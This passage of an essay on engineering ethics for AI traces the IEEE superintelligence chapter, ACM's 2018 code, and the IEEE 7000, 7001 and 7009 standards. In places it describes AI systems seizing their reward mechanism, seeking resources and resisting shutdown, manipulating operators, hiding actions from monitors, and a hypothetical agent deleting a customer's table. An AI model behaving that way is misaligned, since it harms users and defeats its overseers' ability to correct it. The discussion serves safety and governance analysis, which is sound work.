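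Each committee set out a series of "issues", usually with some background and a "candidate recommendation", so called to show that nothing was final. Anyone could email comments until 6 March 2017, and IEEE promised to publish them by 10 April. The committees would then consider them at a meeting in Austin in June, before preparing a second version.

This was much looser than the procedure for an IEEE standard. The initiative ran under Industry Connections, a programme in which groups develop ideas that may later become standards. The document went through no formal ballot. IEEE stated in capital letters that it was not an IEEE standard, and added that it was not a code of ethics, position, policy statement or formal report. Committee members might not have agreed on everything in their own sections. Lach had reviewed the whole text and affirmed its importance, so IEEE was clearly willing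 to publish warnings about superintelligence under its name, but it had not adopted them.

### Who wrote the superintelligence chapter

The seven-page chapter was about how to make AGI and superintelligence safe and beneficial. Its committee had two co-chairs, Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah. Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Mallah was director of AI projects at FLI and also ran advanced analytics at Cambridge Semantics, a software company.

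IEEE listed only four other members. Bart Selman of Cornell had co-chaired the AAAI panel. Yampolskiy had proposed "AI safety engineering" with Joshua Fox. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Carrick Flynn was a research assistant at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Mallah, Selman, Yampolskiy and Christiano had all signed the open letter.

The first detailed treatment of superintelligence published under IEEE's name came mainly from people who already worked on the problem, several of them at organisations founded to address it. Their background is a reason not to read the chapter as the opinion of ordinary engineers, and it explains why the recommendations were far more specific than anything IEEE Spectrum had printed in 2008.

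### What the committee recommended

The committee's first issue was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. Engineers often give an AI system an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should achieve. If they write it badly, the system may pursue something they never wanted. Drawing on a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, the committee said that a system might seize control of the mechanism that gives it rewards, fail when conditions differ from those in its training, or try something harmful while exploring what works.

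The committee also took up an argument from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A system will usually make more progress toward its final goal, whatever that is, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A sufficiently capable system is therefore likely to seek resources and protect itself unless its designers specifically prevent this. The argument does not depend on the machine being hostile or conscious, so it is not refuted by the doubts about machine consciousness that had filled much of the 2008 debate.

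The committee recommended that research teams put much more effort into safety as their systems improved, and it gave them five goals:

- contribute to research on specific safety problems
- make AI systems transparent enough for their operators to understand the reasoning
- build secure environments for developing and testing systems that might be unsafe
- make sure that systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar situations or a sudden gain in their own abilities
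- keep systems "corrigible", so that they let their operators shut them down and modify them, and help with this or at least do not resist.

The IEEE committee wanted operators to be able to switch off a system even if it tried to stop them. This was firmer than the position of the Royal Academy of Engineering's roundtable, which in 2009 had left open whether an operator should always be able to turn a machine off.

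The second issue was that safety might be hard to add later. The committee compared AI development with evolution, which produced the human brain by keeping whatever small changes worked. Brains are intelligent but very hard to understand, and redesigning one to be trustworthy with unchecked power would be very difficult. AI systems built by similar trial and error might be just as hard to correct. The committee therefore advised teams to choose methods from the start that would make a system easy to align, meaning that its behaviour would match its operators' interests.

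The committee cited the programming language C as an example of what can happen when designers don't think about security. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the length at the beginning. Its designers chose this to save memory and keep the code elegant. But it made it easy for a program to write past the end of the memory set aside for the text, and attackers have exploited such errors ever since. The committee suggested that the designers might have avoided the problem if they had been thinking about security.

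The committee wanted potentially dangerous systems to be "safe by design", with restrictions and monitors serving only as a backup. By its definition, a system is unsafe if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and cannot do so only because they have limited its actions, since safety then depends entirely on those limits holding.

This was good advice, but the industry largely did not follow it and may not have been able to. Developers have made today's most capable models mainly through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its results. The committee had mentioned gradient descent as an example of the evolution-like approach that worried it. A company that took the advice literally might have had no product to sell, because no other method has produced systems of comparable ability.

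Under its third issue, the committee said that researchers would face difficult ethical questions, possibly including whether some AI systems deserved moral consideration, and were likely to be too optimistic about their own projects. It recommended review boards of impartial experts, who would follow a project from the beginning. The organisation would decide in advance which events should lead to a special review, such as a system performing dramatically better than expected, rapidly improving itself or failing to be corrigible.

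The idea came from Yampolskiy and Fox, whose paper the committee cited, but the committee's version was weaker. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed boards that could limit or ban dangerous projects, while the IEEE committee wanted boards to "support and oversee" researchers and did not mention any power to stop them. The committee also pointed out that boards protect companies from legal liability and damage to their reputations, presumably to appeal to managers. Google DeepMind and Lucid AI already had boards, and the committee encouraged other companies to follow their example.

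The committee added that a very powerful AI should be designed to produce good results even if its operators have poor judgement or bad motives, because a team with such a system would face enormous temptations.

Finally, the committee said that very capable AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution and bring unprecedented prosperity, but that nobody could take a good outcome for granted. It asked researchers to share safety findings across companies and countries, but was more cautious about publishing other results because they might help someone build a dangerous system. It wanted researchers to be able to tell the wider AI community, without fear of retribution, when their own laboratory neglected safety, much as Bill Joy had in 2000. It also urged developers to accept Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be "only for the benefit of all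 humanity".

The chapter did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or when very capable systems might arrive and, more importantly for engineers, it included no tests. In 2016 there was no agreed way to measure whether a system was corrigible, so the committee's advice could not have become a technical standard without much more research.

The superintelligence chapter addressed all its recommendations to researchers, developers and their institutions, and none to governments. Under them, a company building a superintelligence would have reviewed itself with the help of a board it had chosen. By contrast, the committee on design methods, elsewhere in the same document, proposed an independent international body to check that products met ethical criteria, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Its examples were parking software for cars and Jibo, a companion robot that was supposed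 to watch people's children.

### Comments on the second version

IEEE kept the chapter in version 2, released in December 2017, and lengthened it by three pages, to pages 73 to 82. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* lists about 70 submissions on the whole document, including sixteen from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and GoodAI, a Czech company that wanted to build AGI, also sent comments. Nobody submitted comments in the name of DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies to which the superintelligence chapter mattered most.

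The most pointed objection to the chapter came from Emil Vlad, who signed as "P. Eng.", the title of a licensed engineer in Canada. Vlad thought the safe-by-design advice was right in theory, but noted that companies often failed to follow similar advice even for existing automated systems. He said the fault usually lay with managers, who were under pressure from customers and competitors to cut costs and meet deadlines. He proposed legal and economic measures to make companies bear the cost of accidents. He also asked how engineers would manage broader ethical values if they could not get basic safety into products.

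This objection applies to much more than one recommendation. The committee had written as if research teams could decide how much care to take, but Vlad argued that somebody else usually decides for them. The objection fits the history of the boiler code, which became binding once legislatures adopted it. But making a company pay after an accident works poorly for a catastrophe, since the damage could exceed the value of everything the company owns.

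Vlad also questioned whether people could understand advanced AI at all. People want such systems partly to solve problems beyond human ability, and the solutions may be beyond human understanding too. He raised this about other sections of the document, but it is equally a problem for the superintelligence committee's goal of transparency. Vlad also suggested that engineers should make AI as ethically neutral as a knife and leave the responsibility to its users. This was nearly the opposite of the committee's aim, which was AI that would turn out well whoever used it. A knife is a poor comparison for a system that can act on its own, although Vlad was right that users in different countries would disagree about which values to build in.

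Other people disagreed about who should do the checking. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, wrote that self-regulation had failed in banking, car manufacturing, drugs and tobacco, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased outside checks. Karen Rivoire, a human resources specialist, thought governance depended on empowering individuals and wanted no more watchdogs. She also wanted IEEE to do more to discourage pictures of robots taking over, because environmental campaigns had shown that frightening people does not work.

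IEEE published the comments exactly as it received them, while the committees were still reviewing them. The collection therefore contains objections but no replies, and it does not show whether Vlad's argument persuaded anyone on the superintelligence committee.

### The chapter disappears

In 2019, IEEE published what it called the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The contents pages list eleven chapters and no longer include the one on superintelligence. By contrast, the section on law had grown from six pages to 71, and there was a new 20-page chapter on machines that recognise or imitate emotions.

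In the acknowledgements, IEEE thanked three committees whose chapters it had been unable to include "for timing reasons". One chapter was on superintelligence, and the other two were on autonomous weapons and extended reality, which covers technologies such as virtual reality headsets. The chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them.

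The absence of extended reality, which was hardly an embarrassing subject, suggests an ordinary delay. Bourgon and Mallah also still chaired their committee, and Mallah still sat on the executive committee, which would be odd if IEEE had wanted to be rid of them. But the superintelligence chapter had been public for more than two years, and superintelligence and weapons were probably the two most contentious subjects in the document, so the chapter may have missed the deadline because its reviewers could not agree on it. The acknowledgements contain no explanation for the delay and no statement that IEEE rejected the chapter.

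Some of the committee's concerns have rough equivalents in the first edition's eight general principles. One principle, which resembles the goal of transparency, is that people should always be able to discover the basis of a system's decision. Another is that creators should guard against "all potential misuses and risks". The executive summary also calls for rules to ensure effective human control over certain decisions, and for governments and companies to identify decisions that they should never delegate to machines.

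These broad principles apply to any autonomous system, including a bank's lending software. The summary's warnings cover privacy, discrimination, lost skills, economic harm and the security of critical infrastructure. Its only reference to the distant future is the phrase "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being". It contains nothing about systems that resist being turned off, review boards for powerful AI, or choosing development methods that make a system easier to align.

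## 2016 to 2026: the codes of ethics and whether they change conduct

ACM's members promise to follow its code of ethics each time they renew their membership, whereas *Ethically Aligned Design* required no commitment from anyone. In 2016 the code was still a list of 24 "imperatives" that ACM (1992) had adopted when the web was new.

### How ACM rewrote its code

ACM's council asked the Committee on Professional Ethics to update the code. The committee recruited a 26-person task force chaired by Don Gotterbarn, an emeritus professor at East Tennessee State University.

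The drafters showed members a first version in December 2016. *Making a Positive Impact*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that members often asked the ethics committee how to apply the code, and that many of their questions in the previous few years had concerned AI, machine learning and robotics. The drafters quoted none of these questions, so it is unclear whether members were asking about biased software or something closer to loss of control. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Gotterbarn said that ACM had begun the revision to keep up with fields such as cybersecurity and AI, not because of the scandals then surrounding companies like Uber and Facebook.

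Two more drafts followed. ACM took comments through a website, by email and at workshops, and ran a member survey that closed on 10 February 2018. Its council adopted the final text on 22 June.

Some members wanted explicit rules for AI. The task force turned them down in 2017, explaining in Communications of the ACM that the code had to suit everyone in computing, from students to managers, and that people could work out the right behaviour for a particular technology from the general principles. It added that separate teaching materials would be much easier to update than the code. This was sensible, since ACM had gone 25 years without revising the code and rules tied to the methods of 2017 would have dated quickly. But the task force didn't quite keep to its policy, because the final code more or less names AI. The 2017 draft already contained a sentence about "self-changing systems",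 and the drafters changed this to "machine learning systems" in the final version.

### What the clauses require

Clause 2.5, on evaluating computer systems and their risks, is the most important for AI. ACM (2018) says professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals should reassess those risks frequently "as the system evolves in use" or not deploy the system. They must also report to "appropriate parties" any issue that might result in major risk.

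That "must" is unusual, since the third draft contained 76 uses of "should" and only three of "must", according to *ACM Code of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM. The drafters reasoned that principles sometimes conflict, and a person who must obey two conflicting rules will break one. The duty to report major risks was still a "should" in that draft, so the drafters strengthened it at the last stage.

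ACM's drafters also changed when reassessment was to happen, from "as the system develops" in 2017 to "as the system evolves in use" in the next draft. The new phrase suits a product that learns from its customers. It fits the most capable AI models less well, because some of the dangers that worried IEEE's superintelligence committee, such as a system that resists correction, could arise while a company is still training a model or using it only internally. ACM does not define deployment, so a company could argue that internal use doesn't count as deployment.

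Clause 1.2 is the general duty to avoid harm. Professionals should carefully analyse the consequences of "emergent properties of systems", meaning behaviour that nobody deliberately designed. The clause does not forbid building weapons, but those responsible for a system meant to cause harm must ensure that the harm is ethically justified. The drafters added this to make clear that members could work in the defence industry, according to their note in ACM's comparison of the second and third drafts.

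Clause 3.7 of the ACM code covers systems that become part of the infrastructure of society, such as those on which commerce, travel, government or health care depends. The leaders of organisations that build them should provide fair access and keep monitoring how people use them. Where no standard of care exists, the first draft said there "may be" a duty to develop one, but the final code gives professionals a duty to ensure that one is developed. The most popular chatbots have arguably become part of society's infrastructure, in which case ACM members who lead work on them should be helping to write the missing standards.

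All three clauses are broad enough to cover catastrophic risk, but none mentions it. In Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, ACM's president, Cherri Pancake, explained the revision with near-term examples, including lending software that was biased against people in certain areas and a face recognition program that had matched members of Congress to criminals' mug shots.

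### The duty to report danger

On whistleblowing, ACM's code comes fairly close to what Bill Joy called for in 2000. The first draft required members to report signs of risk "in the work environment" that might lead to "serious personal or social harm". By the third draft, the duty was no longer limited to the workplace or to serious harm. Professionals now have a duty to report any sign of a risk that might result in harm, and if leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle.

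The drafters also made reporting easier. Every version includes a warning that careless reports can themselves be harmful. In the earlier drafts, people therefore had to assess all relevant aspects of a situation thoroughly before reporting anything. In the final code, they should "carefully assess relevant aspects of the situation". The change could matter to an employee of an AI company who has seen one alarming test result but could hardly have met the older condition without access to the rest of the evidence.

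However, ACM cannot protect that employee from the employer. Clause 1.7 allows a professional to disclose confidential information if it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, but only to "appropriate authorities". ACM doesn't specify who these are, and newspapers probably don't qualify. Clause 2.3 allows people to break an employer's rules for a compelling ethical reason, but they must accept responsibility for doing so. If the employer sued over a broken confidentiality agreement, the court would apply the law, not ACM's code.

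### Clause 2.5 applied to an AI agent

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, such as answering email and paying invoices. In a 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders, 48% were deploying or adopting them, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*. Suppose an engineer's company is about to release an agent and plans to retrain it every week on customer feedback, so its behaviour will change with use. A manager asks the engineer to approve the release.

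Because the agent is a machine learning system, the engineer has to take extraordinary care and decide whether anyone can reliably predict its future risks. No one can, because although the agent has passed the company's tests, after a month of retraining customers will be using a version that nobody has tested. The engineer therefore has to either reassess the agent frequently or not release it.

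ACM doesn't define "frequent". Since the danger comes from change, the engineer could reasonably ask the company to repeat its tests after each retraining, have people read a sample of the agent's actions in between, and decide in advance which results would make them switch it off. If the manager agrees, and the tests cover the serious risks, the engineer can approve the release. If the manager says this would cost too much, the engineer should refuse and take the problem to someone more senior. Clause 2.6 supports the refusal, because a professional's own ethical judgement should be "the final guide" in deciding whether to work on an assignment, but the manager can then give the assignment to somebody else.

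Here the clause lets the engineer turn a vague worry into a specific demand. But a colleague might think one check a year was enough, and the wording would not settle the disagreement.

A bigger weakness is that reassessment helps only if problems show up while the company can still fix them. The company can notice and correct an agent that starts overpaying suppliers, but with an agent that could help someone make a biological weapon, the first failure anyone notices may be the catastrophe. For that system the engineer would do better to rely on clause 2.9, on security, which states that when misuse is predictable "the best option may be to not implement the system".

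Models that anyone can download raise a related difficulty, because their developers cannot reassess copies that other people have modified. Read strictly, clause 2.5 would forbid releasing any downloadable model whose risks are hard to predict, which is probably more than the drafters intended.

### Other codes, and changes since 2018

IEEE changed its code of ethics less. It added the words "intelligent systems" to a clause that commits members to improving people's understanding of new technologies and their effects on society. The clause does not restrict what anyone builds. IEEE's board revised the code again in June 2020, adding commitments to protect privacy and not to retaliate against people who report violations. The part most relevant to catastrophic risk is probably a much older duty to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

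The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, has mainly treated AI as a tool that engineers use in their own work. Its Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on invented cases. In Case 24-02, an engineer used AI to draft a report and to help prepare design documents. The board objected to the engineer's cursory review of the design documents, not to the use of AI itself. It found that the engineer had therefore not kept "responsible charge" of them, the licensing term for genuine professional control. A state board can discipline a licensed engineer for that kind of failure, so this rule is easier to enforce than anything in ACM's code. But it applies to engineers who use AI to design something like a water system, and hardly affects the people who build the AI.

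ACM does not appear to have amended its principles in 2025 or 2026, although it has worked on how people apply them. Wolf (2024) reported in the *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* that the committee had updated the enforcement policy and was exploring the code's role in AI ethics, on a budget of $5,000. The committee was also ready to help a presidential task force on the code. IFIP, an international federation of computing societies, had adopted ACM's code as its own, and ACM was talking to BCS about doing the same. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) describes its own code as "under review" on its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints* page.

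### Complaints and sanctions

ACM can punish only its own members. Under its August 2022 enforcement procedure, an individual could file a complaint about a member, normally within 180 days, and had to identify the clause in question. The chair of the ethics committee could also start a case without a complaint. The chair then decided whether to dismiss the matter, offer the member a way to put things right or open an inquiry.

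The mildest sanction was a letter of admonishment. ACM could also require counselling or community service, ban a member from conferences or from publishing in its journals, and suspend or expel the member. Someone who disputed the recommended sanction could get a hearing before ACM's council, which could act only if three-quarters of all its members voted to. ACM now has a separate appeals committee, and people must file appeals within 30 days.

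ACM has nearly 100,000 members, but few people file complaints under its code. Communications of the ACM reported in early 2023 that ACM had received five to ten such complaints a year since the 2018 revision, and that only two to five of them were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM's publishing arm received about 100 complaints a year over matters such as plagiarism. Because ACM keeps its proceedings confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the complaints under the code concerned dangerous software. When ACM considered disclosing more about its cases, a law firm warned of a significant risk of defamation suits.

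ACM might not act on even a well-founded complaint about an advanced AI model. Under the 2022 procedure, it could decline any case in which another organisation had a more substantial interest, or that was already the subject of legal action or a government investigation. A serious accident at an AI company would probably meet at least one of those conditions. The person complaining would also have to name a responsible ACM member, and the people who decided to release the model might not be members. The ethics committee is aware of this gap, and Wolf listed a small project on applying the code to non-members.

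### The 2018 experiment

A code could still work without punishments if reading it changed what people do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this at North Carolina State University in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), adapting an earlier study of ethical behaviour. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and gave them eleven short scenarios in which a developer faces an ethical decision. According to Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), the scenarios covered the responsibility to report problems, collecting users' data, intellectual property, code quality, honesty to customers, and managing time and staff.

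The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider ACM's code and compared their answers with a control group's. They found no significant difference. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that it was admirable of ACM to keep its code up to date, but that the profession now had to find out what would promote ethical behaviour.

The experiment tested whether reviewing the code shortly before answering changed participants' answers, whereas a professional body hopes its code will work through years of teaching and shared expectations. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so nobody risked losing a job by giving the ethical answer. People may behave worse under real pressure, but that is also when an engineer might most want a code to point to. The result doesn't show that the code has no effect. With 168 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small one, especially if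 most people already chose the ethical option without help.

In an article about the study for its members, NSPE (2024) described a carmaker whose software reduced emissions to the legal level only when it detected an inspection. Some engineers objected, but the company carried on until outsiders discovered the deception, and then faced fines in the billions. Those engineers evidently knew the ethical choice but lacked the power to make it. Emil Vlad had made much the same point about managers to IEEE's superintelligence committee.

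The researchers found a hint that news stories might work better. Participants who knew a story about a particular kind of misconduct were less likely to say they would do it themselves, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that reviews research on software development. However, the sample for this comparison was very small, and people who follow such stories may be more careful to begin with.

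Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, although many people have cited it. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) used it to argue that developers should deliberate about ethics while they build a product rather than rely on codes of conduct. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also used it, along with interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues about what companies did to follow ethical principles. The interviews suggested that some companies disregarded professional ethics and that developers lacked practical tools for applying it. They are separate evidence that principles often fail to reach the people writing the software, but they do not test whether a code can change those people's decisions.

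### The comparison with medicine

When Pancake announced the new code, she compared it with the Hippocratic oath. A year later, Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, questioned that kind of comparison in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and these closely resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that they were unlikely to work as well because AI development lacks four things that support medical ethics.

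Doctors are supposed to share the aim of putting the patient's health first, and they have a duty of loyalty to the patient, while AI developers usually work for a company whose interests may conflict with those of its users. Over a long history, doctors have also worked out what good practice means, and medicine has proven methods for turning principles into everyday decisions. A doctor who behaves badly can face a lawsuit or lose the right to practise.

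Accountability is probably the most important of these. The people who wrote the boiler code did not all share an aim, but states could still enforce it. A common aim and a long tradition make it easier to agree on rules, but they would not have kept a dangerous boiler out of service. Nobody can enforce ACM's code in that way because the attempt to license software engineers failed.

ACM's drafters had claimed much less for their code than Mittelstadt's comparison would require. They wrote in Communications of the ACM that ACM had shifted its emphasis in 1992 from monitoring members to educating them, and they accepted that a code has little influence if nobody reads it. They hoped the new code would help people reason about unfamiliar problems and resist pressure to act unethically. Pancake's favourite response came from a young programmer who, after reading the code, knew what to say the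 next time the boss asked for "something like that".

This is a reasonable defence, and the experiment by McNamara and colleagues does not refute it, because the participants had no boss to argue with. But one programmer's comment is weak evidence. Working engineers also have to know about the code before it can help them, and in 2024 only about four of the ethics committee's 21 members came from industry. A better test would follow engineers through real disputes with their managers and compare the outcomes for those who cited a code and those who didn't.

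## 2017 to 2026: the IEEE 7000 standards and what they require

ACM kept its code general on purpose, so an engineer who has promised to take "extraordinary care" must look elsewhere for details. IEEE's standards arm tried to supply some of them in the 7000 series, a family of technical standards on the ethics of robots and AI. The series came out of the same initiative as *Ethically Aligned Design*, but IEEE adopted these standards through its formal procedure, unlike the chapter on superintelligence, which it never adopted.

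### The series so far

IEEE started the first projects in 2016 and several more in 2017, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). The table shows their status as listed in IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects*. That list is undated and contains nothing published after 2024, so some open projects may have finished since. A "P" marks a project that has not yet produced a standard.

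| Number | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7000-2021 | Ethical concerns during design | Published |
| 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published |
| 7002-2022 | Data privacy | Published |
| 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Published |
| P7004 | Data about children and students | Open |
| 7005-2021 | Employers' handling of staff data | Published |
| P7006 | AI agents that manage personal data | Missing from the list |
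| 7007-2021 | Shared definitions for ethical robotics | Published |
| P7008 | "Nudges" that influence users' behaviour | Open |
| 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design | Published |
| P7009.1 | Intervening when a system behaves anomalously | Open |
| 7010-2020 | Effects on human well-being | Published |
| 7014-2024 | Machines that imitate empathy | Published |
| P7010.1, P7011, P7012, P7014.1 and P7015 to P7019 | Various, including news sources, privacy terms and the security of generative models | Open |

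*Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) still mentioned P7006, but IEEE SA's list includes neither P7006 nor 7013. IEEE has probably abandoned both.

Most of the IEEE 7000 standards are process standards, which set out the steps an organisation should take and what it should record. Under IEEE 7010, a typical example, a company chooses indicators of well-being, arranges them in a dashboard, collects data from users, acts on the results and repeats the cycle, according to NorwAI's *IEEE standards on AI*. None of these steps sets a score that the product has to reach. Under IEEE 7001, by contrast, an assessor checks whether the product has particular features.

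### IEEE 7000, step by step

In June 2021, IEEE approved IEEE 7000, the standard that gives the series its name. ISO and IEC adopted it through a fast-track procedure and published it in November 2022 as *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). The standard contains five processes. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains most of them with the example of a fashion shop that wants to track the location of its older customers indoors. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

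The team first describes how and where people will use the system and whom it will affect. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the team through this and the later steps, but is not solely responsible for the ethics.

Next, the team and a broad group of stakeholders list the values at stake. They answer three questions, each taken from a moral theory:

- What good or harm would follow if people used the system on a large scale? (utilitarianism)
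- What would it do to the character of the people affected in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the team's own principles does it touch that they would want society to keep? (duty ethics)

If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question. The team then groups the answers under "core values" and checks the law and the philosophical literature for anything the stakeholders missed. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the results using seven criteria, including that the organisation does not use people merely as a means to an end and that its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the priorities.

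The elderly customers in the shop cared most about helpfulness, such as being able to call an assistant quickly, and were willing to give up some privacy for it. But those ranking the values must also consider existing laws and ethical guidelines, which Spiekermann and Winkler expected to move privacy back up the list.

In the third process, the team turns each value into requirements. Privacy might lead to a requirement that customers can consent easily after reading information that a layperson can understand. A requirement can include a number for testers to check later. Some requirements have nothing to do with software. For example, if a shop's app has a help button, the shop needs enough staff to answer the calls.

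The team then identifies what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and designs a control against each threat. Where health or security is at stake, the team also estimates how likely the threat is and how much damage it could do, and records whatever risk remains.

The fifth process, transparency management, covers communication and record-keeping throughout the project. A document called the Value Register links each value to its requirements, threats and controls. An outsider with access to it could find out why the shop's app has a help button, or why the company rejected another feature.

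The standard leaves its users to decide what is ethical, and according to its text, following it "cannot guarantee" an ethical system. It also fits general AI models poorly. The drafters expected it to work best when an organisation knows where and how people will use a product, and less well for something like a computer chip with many uses. A company that builds a language tutor on a general model can interview pupils and teachers, but the model's developer would have to interview representatives of nearly everyone.

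Control over AI systems gets a two-page annex, which is informative, meaning that it contains no requirements.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described the draft transparency standard they were helping to write. They defined transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the stakeholder can understand.

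A pensioner with a care robot needs different information from an engineer, so the draft has separate scales, each from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For the public, level 1 requires a machine to identify itself as a machine. Certifiers need at least documents showing how the manufacturer checked the system, and at higher levels they may need source code and details of the training data. The published version kept the five levels, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. IEEE (2022) included chatbots in its scope.

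Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot could comply by coming with a user manual. Winfield and colleagues wrote that it would be misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its score for each group. They wanted designers to choose suitable levels through an ethical risk assessment, but the draft sets no higher minimum for dangerous systems.

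They tried the scales on two invented products. RoboTED, a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes, reached levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for everyone else. These levels assumed that its makers had added a data recorder, because the original design had none and investigators could hardly have examined an accident without one. The designers of the second product, a vacuum cleaner for hospitals, settled for level 3 for investigators, reasoning that a machine with few behaviours and no ability to learn did not need to log the reasons for its decisions.

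Winfield and colleagues left artificial general intelligence out of the draft and expected to update the standard when necessary. But they deliberately set the upper levels beyond what robots could do in 2021. For users, level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if…?" Current AI systems answer both questions fluently, but it is much harder to tell whether the answers are true.

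### A coding agent under IEEE 7001

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that edits customers' code and runs commands on their computers overnight. One night, while trying to speed up a slow report, the agent deletes a table containing all of a customer's orders.

Following the reasoning in the vacuum cleaner example, an agent with such a wide range of behaviours needs a high level for investigators. Level 5 seems right, because one night's log could contain thousands of entries, too many for anyone to read without good tools. The levels for investigators are cumulative, so the developer must also meet levels 1 to 4. The levels for users are not cumulative, so the developer could sensibly choose levels 1, 3 and 4 and skip the interactive simulation at level 2. The draft does not define level 5 for users.

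The table adapts the draft's abbreviated wording for robots to this agent.

| Group and level | What the draft asks of a robot | What the developer would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Users, 1 | A manual on how it behaves in different circumstances | A manual covering which files and commands the agent can use, when it asks permission and how it tends to go wrong |
| Users, 3 | An explanation of its last action on request | The function, and tests of whether its explanations are accurate |
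| Users, 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | The function, and tests comparing its answers with what the agent later does |
| Investigators, 1 | A recording of its surroundings before and during an accident | Copies of the code, data and settings, so that investigators can replay the session |
| Investigators, 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements | A time-stamped log of what the agent read, what people told it and every command it ran |
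| Investigators, 3 | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions | The same log in an open format, with the agent's plans and changes of plan |
| Investigators, 4 | The reasons for those decisions | A reason for each plan, and evidence that it was the real one |
| Investigators, 5 | Tools for visualising the log | A viewer that lets investigators search and follow the session |

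After the accident, a level 2 log would show the command that deleted the table and when the agent ran it. A level 3 log would also show that the agent had decided to remove duplicate tables. Investigators would need a level 4 log to learn why it mistook the orders table for a duplicate.

The developer would struggle to meet Level 4. A language model produces an explanation much as it produces any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without describing what caused the action. The draft's definition of transparency requires honest information about causes, but an assessor only has to decide whether the feature is present, so a lenient one might pass any agent that always has an answer. A developer who took the definition seriously would test the agent's explanations with experiments. If the agent claims that it deleted the table because the name ended in "copy", the developer can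 rename the table, run the task again and see whether the agent leaves it alone.

Without such evidence, the developer should claim only level 1 for users and level 3 for investigators, however good its viewer is. Winfield and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty, noting that an explanation adds an interpretation that may be wrong and can make people trust a system too much.

Even a perfect score would not have saved the customer's orders. The logs would help the developer prevent a second accident, but preventing the first is covered by a different standard.

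### IEEE 7009 and failing safely

Of the published standards in the series, IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024) comes closest to the problem of losing control of AI. IEEE SA describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous systems. A fail-safe mechanism puts a machine into a harmless state when something goes wrong, like the brakes on many trains, which clamp on automatically if they lose air pressure.

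IEEE's standard for fail-safe design took seven years to develop. The original project authorisation, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), called for procedures to measure and certify how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. IEEE SA's description of the finished standard does not mention the scale. Wallace, in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls the result a "requirement-based framework". If the scale was dropped, customers cannot use the standard to compare two products the way they could with IEEE 7001.

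Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group, also released the list of literature it had collected. The current version has 505 sources, including some for a follow-up standard, and nearly three-quarters are systematic reviews. The group searched for terms such as "anomaly", "error", "monitor", "recover" and "robust", but had no search term for deception, manipulation or resistance to shutdown. This suggests that the group was mainly thinking about systems that malfunction. It is only weak evidence about the standard itself, because the group could find literature in other ways, and Wallace warns that a source on the list did not necessarily influence the text.

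A coding agent that mistakes the orders table for a duplicate has malfunctioned, and ordinary fail-safe design could limit the damage. The developer could make the agent back up a table before deleting it, or have a separate program halt the session when it sees an unusual command. These measures work because the agent is not trying to get around them. IEEE's superintelligence committee had worried about a system that resists its operators. Such a system might hide its actions from the monitor or wait until nobody was checking, so a mechanism that responds to signs of failure might never activate.

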